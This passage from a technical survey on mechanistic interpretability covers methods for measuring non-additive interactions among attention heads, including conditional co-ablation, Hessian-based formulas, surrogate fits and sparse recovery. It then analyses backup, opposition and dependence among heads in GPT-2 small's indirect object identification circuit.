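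Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads by replacing their outputs with their values on sentences containing three unrelated names. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object identification circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads therefore raises the logit difference by about 1 once the circuit is gone, although it lowered it by 0.46 in the intact model when Wang and colleagues ran their version of the experiment with mean ablation. The two groups appear to have a negative interaction of about −1.5, even though the circuit contains the name movers and their backups, whose interaction is positive. A single total for all 144 heads would combine these negative and positive interactions.

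A researcher can look for the source of a difference by splitting the set in half. The damage from ablating everything, minus the damages from ablating each half, is the sum of all interactions with members in both halves. Splitting each half again narrows the search. The search has to continue even if one level gives a total of zero. In the four-head example, splitting the heads into {A, B} and {C, D} also gives zero, and only the next split reveals the +1 and the −1.

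### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation to find components that interact with ones a researcher already knows are important. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers, and measures four versions of the model for each candidate head $u$: intact, without $u$, without $S$, and without both. These measurements show how much the effect of ablating $u$ changes once $S$ is removed.

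In terms of damage, the change is

$$D(S \cup \{u\}) - D(S) - D(\{u\}) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\}).$$

The identity follows from expanding joint damage into interaction terms. $D(S \cup \{u\})$ is the sum of the terms for every subset of $S \cup \{u\}$. The terms for subsets without $u$ add up to $D(S)$, and the term for $u$ alone is $D(\{u\})$. Subtracting both leaves the sum of all terms, of every order, that link $u$ to at least one member of $S$. For the three name movers, there are seven such terms per candidate: three pairs, three triples and one set of four.

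The two runs without a candidate are the same for all candidates, so the method needs two runs per candidate plus two. For the 141 heads other than the name movers, that is 284 runs. Testing each candidate against each name mover separately would take more runs and would still miss interactions among three or four heads.

Gong and colleagues compare the logits of every word in the vocabulary, so they don't have to specify a right and a wrong answer. They measure the size of an effect as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each word by the probability that the intact model gives it. Shifting every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, and this measure correctly counts it as no effect. A candidate's score is the size of its effect when $S$ is removed minus the size of its effect when $S$ is present. Without the subtraction, any head that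 was important all along would also rank highly.

They also prove that information about individual heads in the intact model can be insufficient to identify backup heads. They construct a backup head and an irrelevant head that have the same activations and gradients, and neither has any effect when ablated alone. Any score based only on these quantities must treat the two heads equally, but conditional co-ablation distinguishes them. On GPT-2 small, the method ranks the known backup heads well ahead of most other heads.

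The procedure's main limitation is that someone must choose $S$. Repeating it with each head in turn as the primary set avoids this choice but amounts to testing every pair. Opposite interactions can also cancel in the sum, as when a head backs up one name mover and depends on another. Finally, the score measures only the size of effects, so it is zero if a head pushes towards the right word when $S$ is present and equally hard against it when $S$ is gone.

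### Interactions as curvature

Ablation experiments treat the network as a black box. A researcher who can compute gradients has another way in, because an interaction is a form of curvature. Take a component A, everything that bypasses it, B, and the function $\Psi$ that turns the residual stream after A into the output. Let $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes in A and B between the two prompts of an activation patching experiment. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove, for smooth $\Psi$, a formula that reads as follows in the sign convention for pairs:

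$$I(A,B) = -\,\delta_A^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B .$$

The Hessian of a function is the table of its second derivatives, which give the change in slope in one direction as the input moves in another. $\bar{H}$ is the Hessian of $\Psi$ averaged over a parallelogram whose corners are the four states in the experiment: both parts at their normal values, only the first at its contrasting value, only the second at its contrasting value, and both at their contrasting values.

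To see where the formula comes from, we can move A a fraction $s$ of the way and B a fraction $t$ of the way from the contrasting prompt to the normal one, and call the output $g(s,t)$. Then

$$g(1,1) - g(0,1) - g(1,0) + g(0,0) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\, \partial t}\; ds\, dt,$$

and by the chain rule the mixed derivative at each point is $\delta_A^\top H \delta_B$. The left side is the negative of the pairwise interaction. For a simple case, let $\Psi(z) = z^2$ with $z = 0$ on the contrasting prompt, and let A add 1 and B add 2 on the normal one. The outputs are 9 with both, 4 without A, 1 without B and 0 without either, so the interaction is 4 + 1 − 9 − 0 = −4. The second derivative of $z^2$ is 2 everywhere, and −1 × 2 × 2 is also −4.

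The gap between noising and denoising disappears when the later computation is affine, because the Hessian of an affine function is zero. The interaction also vanishes if the later computation is nonlinear but separable, meaning that it processes the two changes separately and adds the results. Curvature creates an interaction only where the network applies a nonlinear function to both changes together, so two heads that feed different MLP neurons don't interact through those neurons.

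The formula applies directly to two heads in the same layer, because neither takes the other's output as input. If the heads are in different layers, ablating the earlier one also changes the later one, which adds a further contribution.

#### Correcting attribution patching

Averaging a Hessian over a parallelogram takes a lot of computation, so practical methods evaluate it at one point or a few. Attribution patching, the most common gradient method, doesn't use the Hessian. It runs the model once, computes the slope of the output with respect to every component's activation in one backward pass, and multiplies each slope by the change that patching would cause in that activation. This estimates every component's effect with roughly as much computation as a single experiment. The estimate is exact if the output responds linearly to the change.

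Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the error. For a change $\delta$ in one component it is

$$\tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta + \text{a remainder that grows as } \|\delta\|^3 .$$

A second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ without building the full Hessian, so correcting the first term takes about three times the computation of one backward pass. If the ratio of this correction to the original estimate is near 1, that is a warning sign that the curvature could cancel the estimated effect or double it.

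The relevant curvature is that of the whole network after the component. For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang found that the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). A correction based on the neuron alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, attribution patching's estimates for the five most important heads were off by an average of 18% of the range of true effects. The correction reduced this error to 12%, and splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced it to 3%. The single correction also moved one of the duplicate token heads, which ranked seventh by true effect, from 27th to 12th in the estimated ranking. But in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the single correction increased the error from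 22% to 47%, because the patches moved the activations too far for a second-order approximation. Using five steps reduced the error to 18%.

These corrections improve the estimated effect of patching one component at a time. They omit the terms $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\, \delta_j$ that link two components, so they don't estimate pairwise interactions among heads. Zhang and Wang note that such terms matter when patching several components together, and estimate that measuring them takes a number of Hessian products that grows as $n^2$.

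Curvature at a single point can also miss interactions, which is a serious problem for backups. Suppose the output is $\min(1, a + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of two heads and both equal 1. Either head alone keeps the output at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0, an interaction of +1. A Hessian measured at the intact state misses this because the function is flat around $a + b = 2$, so its slope and curvature are zero there. All the curvature lies along the line $a + b = 1$, which the experiment crosses on the way to ablating both heads.

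### Fitting a simpler model to random ablations

Another strategy is to ablate many random sets and fit a simple function, called a surrogate, that predicts the results. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). For one input, they ablate a random set containing a fixed fraction of the components, record the output, and repeat this many times. They then use linear regression to fit

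$$\hat{Y}(C) = b + \sum_{i \notin C} w_i ,$$

where $C$ is the ablated set and $w_i$ is the score of component $i$. This is an additive account, fitted to joint ablations instead of single ones.

The number of runs is large but grows more slowly than the number of components. Shah and colleagues used 50,000 runs for an image classifier with 2,306 components, 100,000 for one with 22,720 and 200,000 for one with 82,944. In the largest model, each run ablated 5% of the components. They acknowledge that a linear function is the wrong kind of model for a network with many nonlinear interactions, but found that it predicted the effects of new ablations of the same kind well.

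How such a fit represents an interaction depends on how often the experiment ablates each component. Suppose either of two components is enough on its own (an OR), so ablation does damage only when both are missing. If the experiment ablates each of them independently in a fraction $\alpha$ of the runs, the regression gives each a score of $\alpha$, because that is how often the other one is missing. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the surrogate predicts that ablating both does a damage of 0.10, when the true damage is 1. This error hardly affects the overall fit, because both components are missing in only one run in 400, and the pair contributes about a twentieth as much variation to the results as a single independent component with an effect of 1.

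A more flexible surrogate can represent interactions. According to Samy Mammeri's page at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, his 2025 method keeps COAR's procedure but replaces the linear function with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. In such a network, each connection applies its own learned curve to a single number, and each node only adds its inputs. The fitted function is smooth, so a researcher can identify interactions from its mixed derivatives. A function of the form $f(x) + g(y)$ has a mixed derivative $\partial^2/\partial x\,\partial y$ of zero, so any non-zero value indicates an interaction.

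Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, applied the idea to transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in an accelerator. Despite the title, they perturbed the input particles rather than the network's components. For each jet, they added random noise 50,000 times to the properties of up to 32 particles, fitted a surrogate to the changes in the output, and took its second and third mixed derivatives at the unperturbed jet. They compared the resulting ranking of particle pairs and triples with one based on how much each group contributes to standard physics measures of a jet's internal structure.

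For jets with two prongs, the rankings of pairs had a correlation of about 0.3 in a transformer that receives information about particle pairs as an extra input, and about zero in an ordinary transformer. With eight layers, the surrogate explained a median of 99% of the variation in the first network's output under new perturbations, but only 85% to 88% in the ordinary one. It explained nearly 100% in an ordinary transformer with one layer. The weak correlation for the deeper ordinary network may therefore partly reflect a poor surrogate. Derivatives are also harder to estimate than values, since two functions can nearly agree at every sampled point and still curve differently.

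### Sparse recovery

A surrogate with a term for every set of up to five heads in GPT-2 small would need about 499 million coefficients. If nearly all of them are zero, sparse recovery can find the few that aren't without fitting the rest. Kang and colleagues' algorithm, SPEX, applies sparse recovery to the Fourier form of the output, which has one coefficient for each set of components.

The algorithm chooses its ablations so that a small batch of runs gives a short list of totals, each of which is the sum of the coefficients of many sets. If only one set in a total has a large coefficient, the total is approximately that coefficient. To identify the set, we can repeat the batch with head 1 reversed in every run, so that it is present where it was ablated and ablated where it was present. This flips the sign of the Fourier coefficient of every set that contains head 1 and leaves the others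 unchanged. We can then do the same for each of the other heads. If the total changes sign when we reverse head 2 or head 4 alone, but not when we reverse head 1 or head 3 alone, the set is {2, 4}.

Reversing one head at a time would take as many batches as there are heads. Kang and colleagues instead reverse groups of components, which they choose with an error-correcting code of the kind that engineers use to send messages over noisy channels. The pattern of sign changes acts as the message, and the code recovers the set even if some of the signs are wrong. The number of runs is about

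$$3 \times 2^8 \times 5 \times \log_2 n ,$$

where 3 is the number of independent ways of grouping sets into totals, $2^8$ is the number of totals in each, and 5 is roughly the largest set that the code can identify. For 144 components this comes to about 27,500. Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to the words and sentences of a prompt, not to components of the network.

ProxySPEX, the successor by Butler and colleagues, uses about a tenth as many runs for explanations of similar accuracy. It relies on a second assumption, that interactions are hierarchical: if a set of three matters, so do some of the pairs inside it. The procedure has three steps:

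- Ablate random sets, leaving out each component with a probability of one half, and record the outputs.
- Fit gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.
- Compute the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly, and keep the largest. In their tests about 200 were enough.

Decision trees suit hierarchical functions because they grow one split at a time. If A has an effect on its own and B matters only when A is present, the tree can split on A and then on B in the branch where A is present. In an XOR, neither component has an average effect, so no first split reduces the error and there is no basis for splitting further. Butler and colleagues confirmed that trees perform poorly on artificial functions made of random five-way interactions without any smaller ones.

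Backups fare better under this assumption than they might seem to. When any one of three heads is enough, the single and pairwise terms counted from the intact network are all zero, which looks like the opposite of a hierarchy. In Fourier form the damage is

$$\tfrac18 (1 + t_A)(1 + t_B)(1 + t_C),$$

where $t$ is +1 for an ablated head and −1 for a present one. Multiplying this out gives a coefficient of 1/8 for every set, including each single head and each pair, so the hierarchy is complete. With twenty interchangeable heads, though, the function has more than a million coefficients, each about one in a million in size, and a random half of the heads almost never includes all twenty. No sparse method would find that interaction.

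#### ProxySPEX on attention heads

Butler and colleagues also tested ProxySPEX on attention heads in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They used three groups of 96 heads, one from the first three layers, one from layers 14 to 16 and one from the last three layers. For each group they ablated 5,000 random subsets, which took about two and a half hours, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to remove, and tested the smaller models on the remaining 111 questions. These models were more accurate than those chosen using a sparse linear fit or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size.

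The share of the fitted variation that came from interactions rose markedly in the later layers, mostly through interactions between heads in the same layer. This is limited evidence about the intact model, because each run removed half the heads in the group on average. Butler and colleagues also scaled up the remaining heads in each layer to compensate, which itself created an interaction within the layer, since each head's contribution depended on how many others were present. The scaling may have inflated the interaction totals, but it can't easily explain the rise with depth because the rule was the same in all three groups.

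### Evidence that interactions are sparse

Sparse recovery works only if few terms are large. The most developed argument that this is so comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, consider a network whose input has $n$ parts, such as words, and count interactions from the state in which every part is masked. They make three assumptions:

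- There are no interactions above some order $M$.
- The output rises, on average, as more of the input becomes visible.
- It doesn't fall too steeply as parts disappear: the average output with $m'$ parts visible is at least $(m'/m)^p$ times the average with $m$ visible, where $m' \le m$ and $p$ is a constant.

Under these conditions, the sum of the terms of any given order grows no faster than roughly $n^p$. Unless the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, only a limited number of them can be large. The number above a threshold $\tau$ is at most of the order $n^{p+\delta}/(\tau|\eta|)$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of the total effect that survives cancellation and $\delta$ is a correction to the exponent. If cancellation is nearly complete, $\eta$ is tiny and the bound is too loose to be useful.

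To test the theory, Ren and colleagues selected ten words from each of 1,000 sentences and computed all 1,024 terms in three language models. They counted a term as salient if it was at least 5% as large as the largest one. The models averaged 29, 51 and 30 salient terms per sentence, below the theoretical bounds of 198, 293 and 184. The measured values of $p$ ranged from about 0.9 to 1.5. Between 85% and 90% of sentences satisfied the second assumption, and the rest had more salient terms but still fewer than 80 on average.

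They also list cases where sparsity fails. One is a task that depends on every input, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Another is random noise in the output, which high-order terms amplify. A third is a large OR with the masked state as the baseline, such as recognising the sky from any one of many blue patches.

More recent work from the group handles ORs by splitting the output into AND interactions and OR interactions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to models from several families, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and reports 50 to 150 salient interactions per prompt. The method learns the split that makes the terms as sparse as possible, so the count is for the most compact explanation it found, and another way of counting could yield more terms for the same network.

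All of these interactions are among input words, not among components of the network. Hundreds of heads that depend on one another could produce only a few word interactions, and heads that never interact could produce many, since a single head compares words with each other when it computes its attention weights. Ren and colleagues tested their assumptions by masking words, so whether the assumptions hold when a researcher ablates heads would have to be tested separately. The ProxySPEX experiment on Llama gives some indirect support, because a sparse fit was good enough to choose which heads to remove.

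### When to add interaction terms

With so many methods available, a researcher needs a way to decide when the extra runs are worthwhile. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats all of them as versions of one problem, by analogy with scanners that reconstruct an object from many partial views. Each experiment gives one equation in

$$\tilde{y} = A x + w .$$

Each row of $A$ records which components the researcher changed and by how much, $\tilde{y}$ holds the measured responses, $x$ lists the unknown effects, and $w$ is the error of the linear prediction. Patching one component at a time gives rows with one nonzero entry, while COAR gives rows with many. To include pairwise interactions, the researcher adds a column for each pair, containing the product of the two components' entries. For 144 heads, this raises the number of columns from 144 to 10,440.

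Erramilli proposes starting with the cheapest estimate and adding to it only when it fails:

1. Estimate the effects with gradients, or with an additive fit to ablations if gradients are unavailable.
2. Use the estimate to predict interventions that played no part in the fitting, of the size that matters in practice.
3. If the predictions are off, try a small correction, such as multiplying all the effects by one number. This needs only a handful of extra runs.
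4. Add pairwise terms only if the error stays above the noise level and the pairwise terms reduce it repeatably.

The third step matters because an error doesn't always mean that components interact. Gradients describe tiny changes, and a large change may have a smaller effect per unit because the response levels off. Rescaling can correct for this, but it can't account for an effect that appears only when two components change together.

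Very small interventions also make the prediction less accurate, because they magnify measurement error. Erramilli bounds the error of the linear prediction by terms that include $\tfrac12 L \kappa^2 \varepsilon + \tau/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the intervention, $L$ bounds the curvature, $\kappa$ measures how far a typical intervention moves the activations, and $\tau$ is the error in each measured difference that doesn't cancel between the two runs. The curvature term grows with $\varepsilon$ and the measurement term shrinks, so the bound is smallest at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{2\tau/(L\kappa^2)}$.

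Held-out tests also help avoid attributing an interaction to the wrong pair. If the only two runs that ablate heads 5 and 9 together are also the only two that ablate heads 5 and 12 together, the columns for the two pairs are identical, and no fitting method can determine which pair interacts. New runs that ablate only one of the pairs can distinguish them. When Erramilli applied the procedure, the results supported adding an interaction term for GPT-2's indirect object circuit but not in a study of how a Qwen model refuses requests.

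The rule depends on which interventions the researcher holds out. If the held-out interventions are also random ablations of 5% of the heads, a pair of heads that back each other up perfectly will hardly affect the error, so the additive account will pass and the researcher will stop before finding the pair. The held-out set needs to include the joint ablations that the explanation is supposed to predict, such as removing all the heads that appear to do the same job.

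## Backup, dependence and opposition in one well-studied circuit

Most of the measured interactions in the indirect object identification circuit come from two sets of experiments on GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues filled one sentence template with different names, places and objects to make four samples of 96 prompts each, and ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each made up of a normal sentence, in which one name occurs twice, and a contrasting sentence from the same template with three unrelated names. They ablated a head by replacing its output on the normal sentence with its output on the contrasting one. Both groups measured the logit difference, but zeroing a head removes its entire output, while swapping the output removes only what depends on the names. Their figures can therefore be compared in sign and rough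 size, but not exactly.

### Backup

Researchers use the term self-repair when a network compensates for the loss of a component. Wang and colleagues found it in this circuit in 2022. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate after an attention layer is ablated. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda traced part of the compensation to normalisation. The newer experiments measure how much of the self-repair involves particular heads.

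On Gong and colleagues' prompts, ablating the three name movers and their eight backups together causes damage of 1.30, while the damages from ablating each one individually add up to 0.67. The excess comes from the interaction between the two groups, because effects nearly add within each group. Ablating the name movers together causes damage of 0.28, compared with 0.30 for the sum of their individual damages. For the backups, the figures are 0.30 and 0.37.

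About 0.45 of this +0.72 interaction comes from terms that link a single backup with the name movers. The average damage from ablating one backup rises from 0.046 in the intact model to 0.102 once the name movers are gone, and the 0.45 is that increase summed over the eight backups. The remaining 0.27 must come from terms that link two or more backups with the name movers, so ablating the backups one by one would miss it.

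The backups respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps, the average damage from ablating a backup rose by nearly the same amount each time. They also ablated the name movers while holding the backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups' output helps preserve the answer. Holding eight random heads fixed in the same way lowered it by 0.27 on average, though the standard deviation across samples was 0.37.

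Backup heads are hard to find from the intact model alone. Conditional co-ablation scores each head by how much its effect grows when the name movers are removed. It ranks a known backup above a head not known to be one 94.1% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance). The best of four methods that use only the intact model scored 0.665. But only four of the eight known backups were in conditional co-ablation's top eight heads, and about six were in its top twenty.

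Some of the apparent errors may be real backups. Wang and colleagues counted a head as a backup if its effect after the knockout exceeded a 2% threshold, a choice they called arbitrary. Gong and colleagues drew up a second list by looking for heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. It included two heads that are missing from the original list, L11H1 and L11H6. (L11H1 means head 1 in layer 11, counting both from zero.)

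The ranking also depends on which heads are missing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the sixteen that best matched the name movers in depth and in the size of their effect on the output. Using these sets in place of the name movers reduced the score to about 0.40, which is below chance, so general disruption doesn't explain the result.

Evidence from other models is less direct because only GPT-2 small has a documented list of backups. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it, and measured how well the model predicted the copy. They then ablated the four strongest induction heads plus the ten heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest. This did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage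 as ablating the same induction heads plus ten random heads. However, ablating ten heads that were important all along would also do more damage than ablating ten random ones. Choosing heads by how much damage ablating them did in the intact model also beat random selection in all eight models, and beat conditional co-ablation in three.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the heads whose effects grow most after an ablation are also the ones that restore performance. They ablated four groups of heads on three kinds of prompt each, and measured how much performance fell when they stopped each remaining head from responding to the ablation. The correlation between this fall and the conditional score was positive in 11 of 12 cases, but averaged only 0.12.

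### Which heads take over

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated each of the eight backups twice, once with the three name movers in place and once with all three ablated. The middle columns show the damage from ablating the backup in each case, and the difference between them is the interaction.

| Backup head | What it attends to | Name movers in place | Name movers ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
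| L10H10 | The right name | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| L10H1 | The right name | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| L9H0 | The right name | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| L10H6 | The right name | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| L9H7 | The second mention of the wrong name | +0.34 | +0.36 | +0.03 |
| L10H2 | Both names equally | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| L11H9 | Both names equally | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| L11H2 | The first mention of the wrong name | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |

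The first four heads behave most like name movers, yet three of them change little when the name movers are removed. L11H2 has the largest interaction. It attends to the wrong name and hurts performance in the intact model, but improves it without the name movers.

The eight interactions in the table add up to about +1.06, which is consistent with the strong interaction that Gong and colleagues found. The comparable total under zero ablation is the 0.45 from single backups. Both experiments therefore show that these heads, as a group, back up the name movers. L11H2 and L10H2 supply about four fifths of the total in the table, while the four heads that resemble name movers supply about a tenth. A group ablation measures only the total, so it would not reveal if three of the heads contributed almost nothing.

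The effect of group ablation also includes interactions among several backups, which the table leaves out. A head that seems inactive when ablated alone might matter if the other backups were missing too.

The kind of ablation could also matter. A name mover with a swapped output still writes the names from the contrasting sentence into the residual stream, while a zeroed one writes nothing, so later heads that read this output receive different inputs in the two experiments. Gong and colleagues' ranking of the backups held up under resampling (0.961) and mean ablation (0.974), but this doesn't settle the question because their score measures changes across the whole vocabulary. For each backup, less than 1% of the effect, measured by its squared size, lies in the direction that separates the right name from the wrong one. A head can therefore respond strongly to the loss of the name movers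 while hardly changing the logit difference.

Restoring L10H10's normal output in the contrasting run raises the logit difference by 0.48, but ablating the head in the normal run lowers the logit difference by only 0.11. The other two unresponsive heads, L10H1 and L9H0, show smaller gaps in the same direction. Something in the normal run makes up for the loss of these heads, and judging by the table, it probably isn't the name movers. Measuring every backup with both kinds of ablation on the same prompts would show whether the method explains the difference, but finding what the three heads overlap with would take a wider search.

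### Opposition

The two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the score of the correct name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 and ablating L11H10 raises it by 0.83. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, reducing its training loss when its prediction is wrong.

The harm the negative name movers do depends on the helpful S-inhibition heads. Without the S-inhibition head L8H6, which turns later heads' attention away from the repeated name, the harm from L10H7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62 and the harm from L11H10 falls from 0.83 to 0.41. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have a positive interaction, between +0.11 and +0.63.

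Ablating L8H6 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.21, and ablating L10H7 alone raises it by 1.25. Ablating both lowers it by 0.60, although the sum of the separate effects is close to zero.

This interaction has the same sign as the one between a name mover and its backup, although neither of the two heads here can do the other's job. A positive interaction means only that one component becomes more useful, or less harmful, when the other is missing.

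The effect of L10H7 changes even more when the name movers are lost. With all three ablated, removing L10H7 lowers the result by 0.27 instead of raising it by 1.25. The interaction is therefore about +1.52, larger than the combined +1.06 from all eight backups measured one at a time. A mechanism that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues named copy suppression in 2024 would explain this. In copy suppression, a head lowers the score of a word in the text when earlier components already predict that word. When the name movers are gone, L10H7 has less to suppress.

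Much of the self-repair in this circuit may therefore come from weakened opposition, in addition to heads that take over a lost function. Gong and colleagues' measurements support this. After they ablated the name movers, the direct contribution of the eight backups grew by 1.11, and that of the 133 other heads, which include the negative name movers, grew by 1.16. L10H7 also appeared repeatedly among the heads whose direct contribution changed most.

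### Dependence

The S-inhibition heads read a signal that comes from duplicate token, induction and previous token heads earlier in the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each of the four S-inhibition heads and each of these nine upstream heads, 36 pairs in all. Every interaction was negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

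The largest interaction was between L8H6 and the induction head L5H5. Ablating L8H6 lowers performance by 1.21 and ablating L5H5 lowers it by 1.08, but ablating both lowers it by 1.79, not the 2.30 expected if the effects were additive. Without L5H5, L8H6 has less of the signal to pass on. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such serial dependencies as AND structures.

Many of the other interactions are small. With 1,000 sentence pairs, even an interaction of −0.004 is distinguishable from zero, but one that small makes no practical difference to an explanation. L8H6 has a larger interaction with each of the nine upstream heads than any other S-inhibition head does.

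Pairwise interactions alone can't fully account for this dependence. L8H6's nine pairwise interactions add up to −1.61, but the damage from ablating it is only 1.21. Without terms involving three or more heads, L8H6 would have an effect of −0.39 once the nine upstream heads were ablated, meaning that removing it would help the model. But if the upstream heads supply everything useful that L8H6 passes on, its effect should fall to about zero, so those terms would have to add up to about +0.4. A chain among the upstream heads would produce such terms. For example, previous token heads feed induction heads, so ablating either kind removes part of the same signal to L8H6, and adding the pairwise terms counts that loss twice.

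### One head against everything that bypasses it

The same experiments show that a single score can badly misrepresent a head. The table shows how much denoising and noising each of six heads changes the logit difference, with the head's rank among all 144 in brackets.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.58 (1) | +0.29 (12) |
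| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | +1.21 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.02 (19) | +1.08 (2) |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.00 (62) | +0.45 (7) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) |

L9H9 has the largest effect of any head when it is the only source of the right name. In the normal run, other heads also write that name and later heads adjust, so ablating L9H9 worsens the answer by only 0.29. The difference between the two effects, +2.28, is L9H9's interaction with everything that bypasses it. Noising, the usual way to rank heads, ranks the circuit's strongest name mover twelfth. L9H6 ranks almost last because ablating it improves the answer, even though the head writes the right name.

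Denoising misses a different group of heads. The contrasting sentence has no repeated name, so a head that helps detect or act on a repetition receives little relevant input there. Of the nine heads upstream of the S-inhibition heads, denoising ranks only L5H5 in the top 26, while noising ranks all nine in the top 26. The rankings also depend on the choice of contrasting sentence. If the two sentences differ only in having the names swapped, noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26.

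A single value for a head's interaction with the rest of the network can also fail to distinguish dependence from opposition. L5H5 (−1.06) and L10H7 (−0.37) both have negative values, but their interactions with L8H6 have opposite signs (−0.50 and +0.63, respectively).

All of these figures are averages, and the effects vary considerably from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than its mean.

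### The circuit against the rest of the model

The largest interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report is between the whole circuit and the remaining heads. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowers it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowers it by 3.68, compared with 6.19 if the two effects added, which gives an interaction of −2.52 after rounding. On 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, ablating every head lowers the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone.

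The design of the ablation helps to explain this result. Only attention heads move information between tokens, and the two sentences in a pair end with the same token. Replacing every head's output with its output on the contrasting sentence therefore gives the model the same final state as it has on that sentence. Neither of the two original names normally occurs in that sentence, so on average the model should have no preference between them. The damage of 3.68 is then roughly the whole intact logit difference, close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on their own prompts.

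When only the circuit is ablated, the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. In the intact model, the same heads raise the logit difference by 1.44. Their contribution changes from +1.44 to −1.08 when the circuit is ablated, and this change of −2.52 is the interaction between them and the circuit.

One possible reason for the reversal is that the wrong name occurs twice in the sentence. Without the S-inhibition signal, heads that copy names from earlier text might favour the more frequent one, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues didn't test this.

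The interaction is stronger than the roughly −1.5 that Wang and colleagues' mean ablation suggests, so its size depends on the type of ablation. Either way, experimenters can't ignore the heads outside the circuit.

### Sorting connections into gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) classifies connections between components by whether the components feeding the same receiver form an AND, an OR or an additive (ADDER) gate with it. Noising can miss inputs of OR gates and denoising can miss inputs of AND gates, so the method searches for a circuit with each. Connections found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising count as OR, and those found by both count as ADDER.

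To check these labels in GPT-2 small, the researchers removed one or two random connections into the same receiver and measured how much the model's output distribution changed on the indirect object task. For AND gates, removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had very little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. These results match the definitions.

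The gate types also match what the heads do. The inputs of an AND gate usually come from heads with different functions, as when an induction head needs both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. The inputs of an OR gate almost always come from heads with the same function, as when several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head. ADDER gates often combine early and late layers, and one of them combines the three name movers at the final output. This agrees with Gong and colleagues' result that the damage from disabling each name mover separately nearly adds up to the damage from disabling them together.

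The labels simplify real behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the induction head L5H5 caused damage of 1.08 even with the other three induction heads in place, so the induction heads can at most partly replace one another.

The proportions of the three types depend heavily on the search method. ACDC, which removes connections one by one if doing so changes the output less than a threshold, finds nearly equal numbers of each. EAP estimates the effect of every connection from gradients and finds far fewer OR connections. EdgePruning learns which connections to keep and finds few AND or OR connections, partly because it scores each connection by its own effect and so assigns each input of a two-input AND gate only half of the gate's effect. If the noising search keeps more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections are mislabeled as AND. To limit this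 error, the researchers have both searches keep the same number of connections. Because the proportions vary with the method, they can't show how much of a network's computation is additive. With all three methods, however, ADDER gates made the largest contribution to the output.

### Non-additivity in other circuits

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested a second known circuit in GPT-2 small, one that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. On 1,000 prompts, they measured the average logit of the year endings above the starting year's last two digits minus the average logit of the other year endings. They ablated an MLP by replacing its output with its average output on prompts where the starting year ends in 01.

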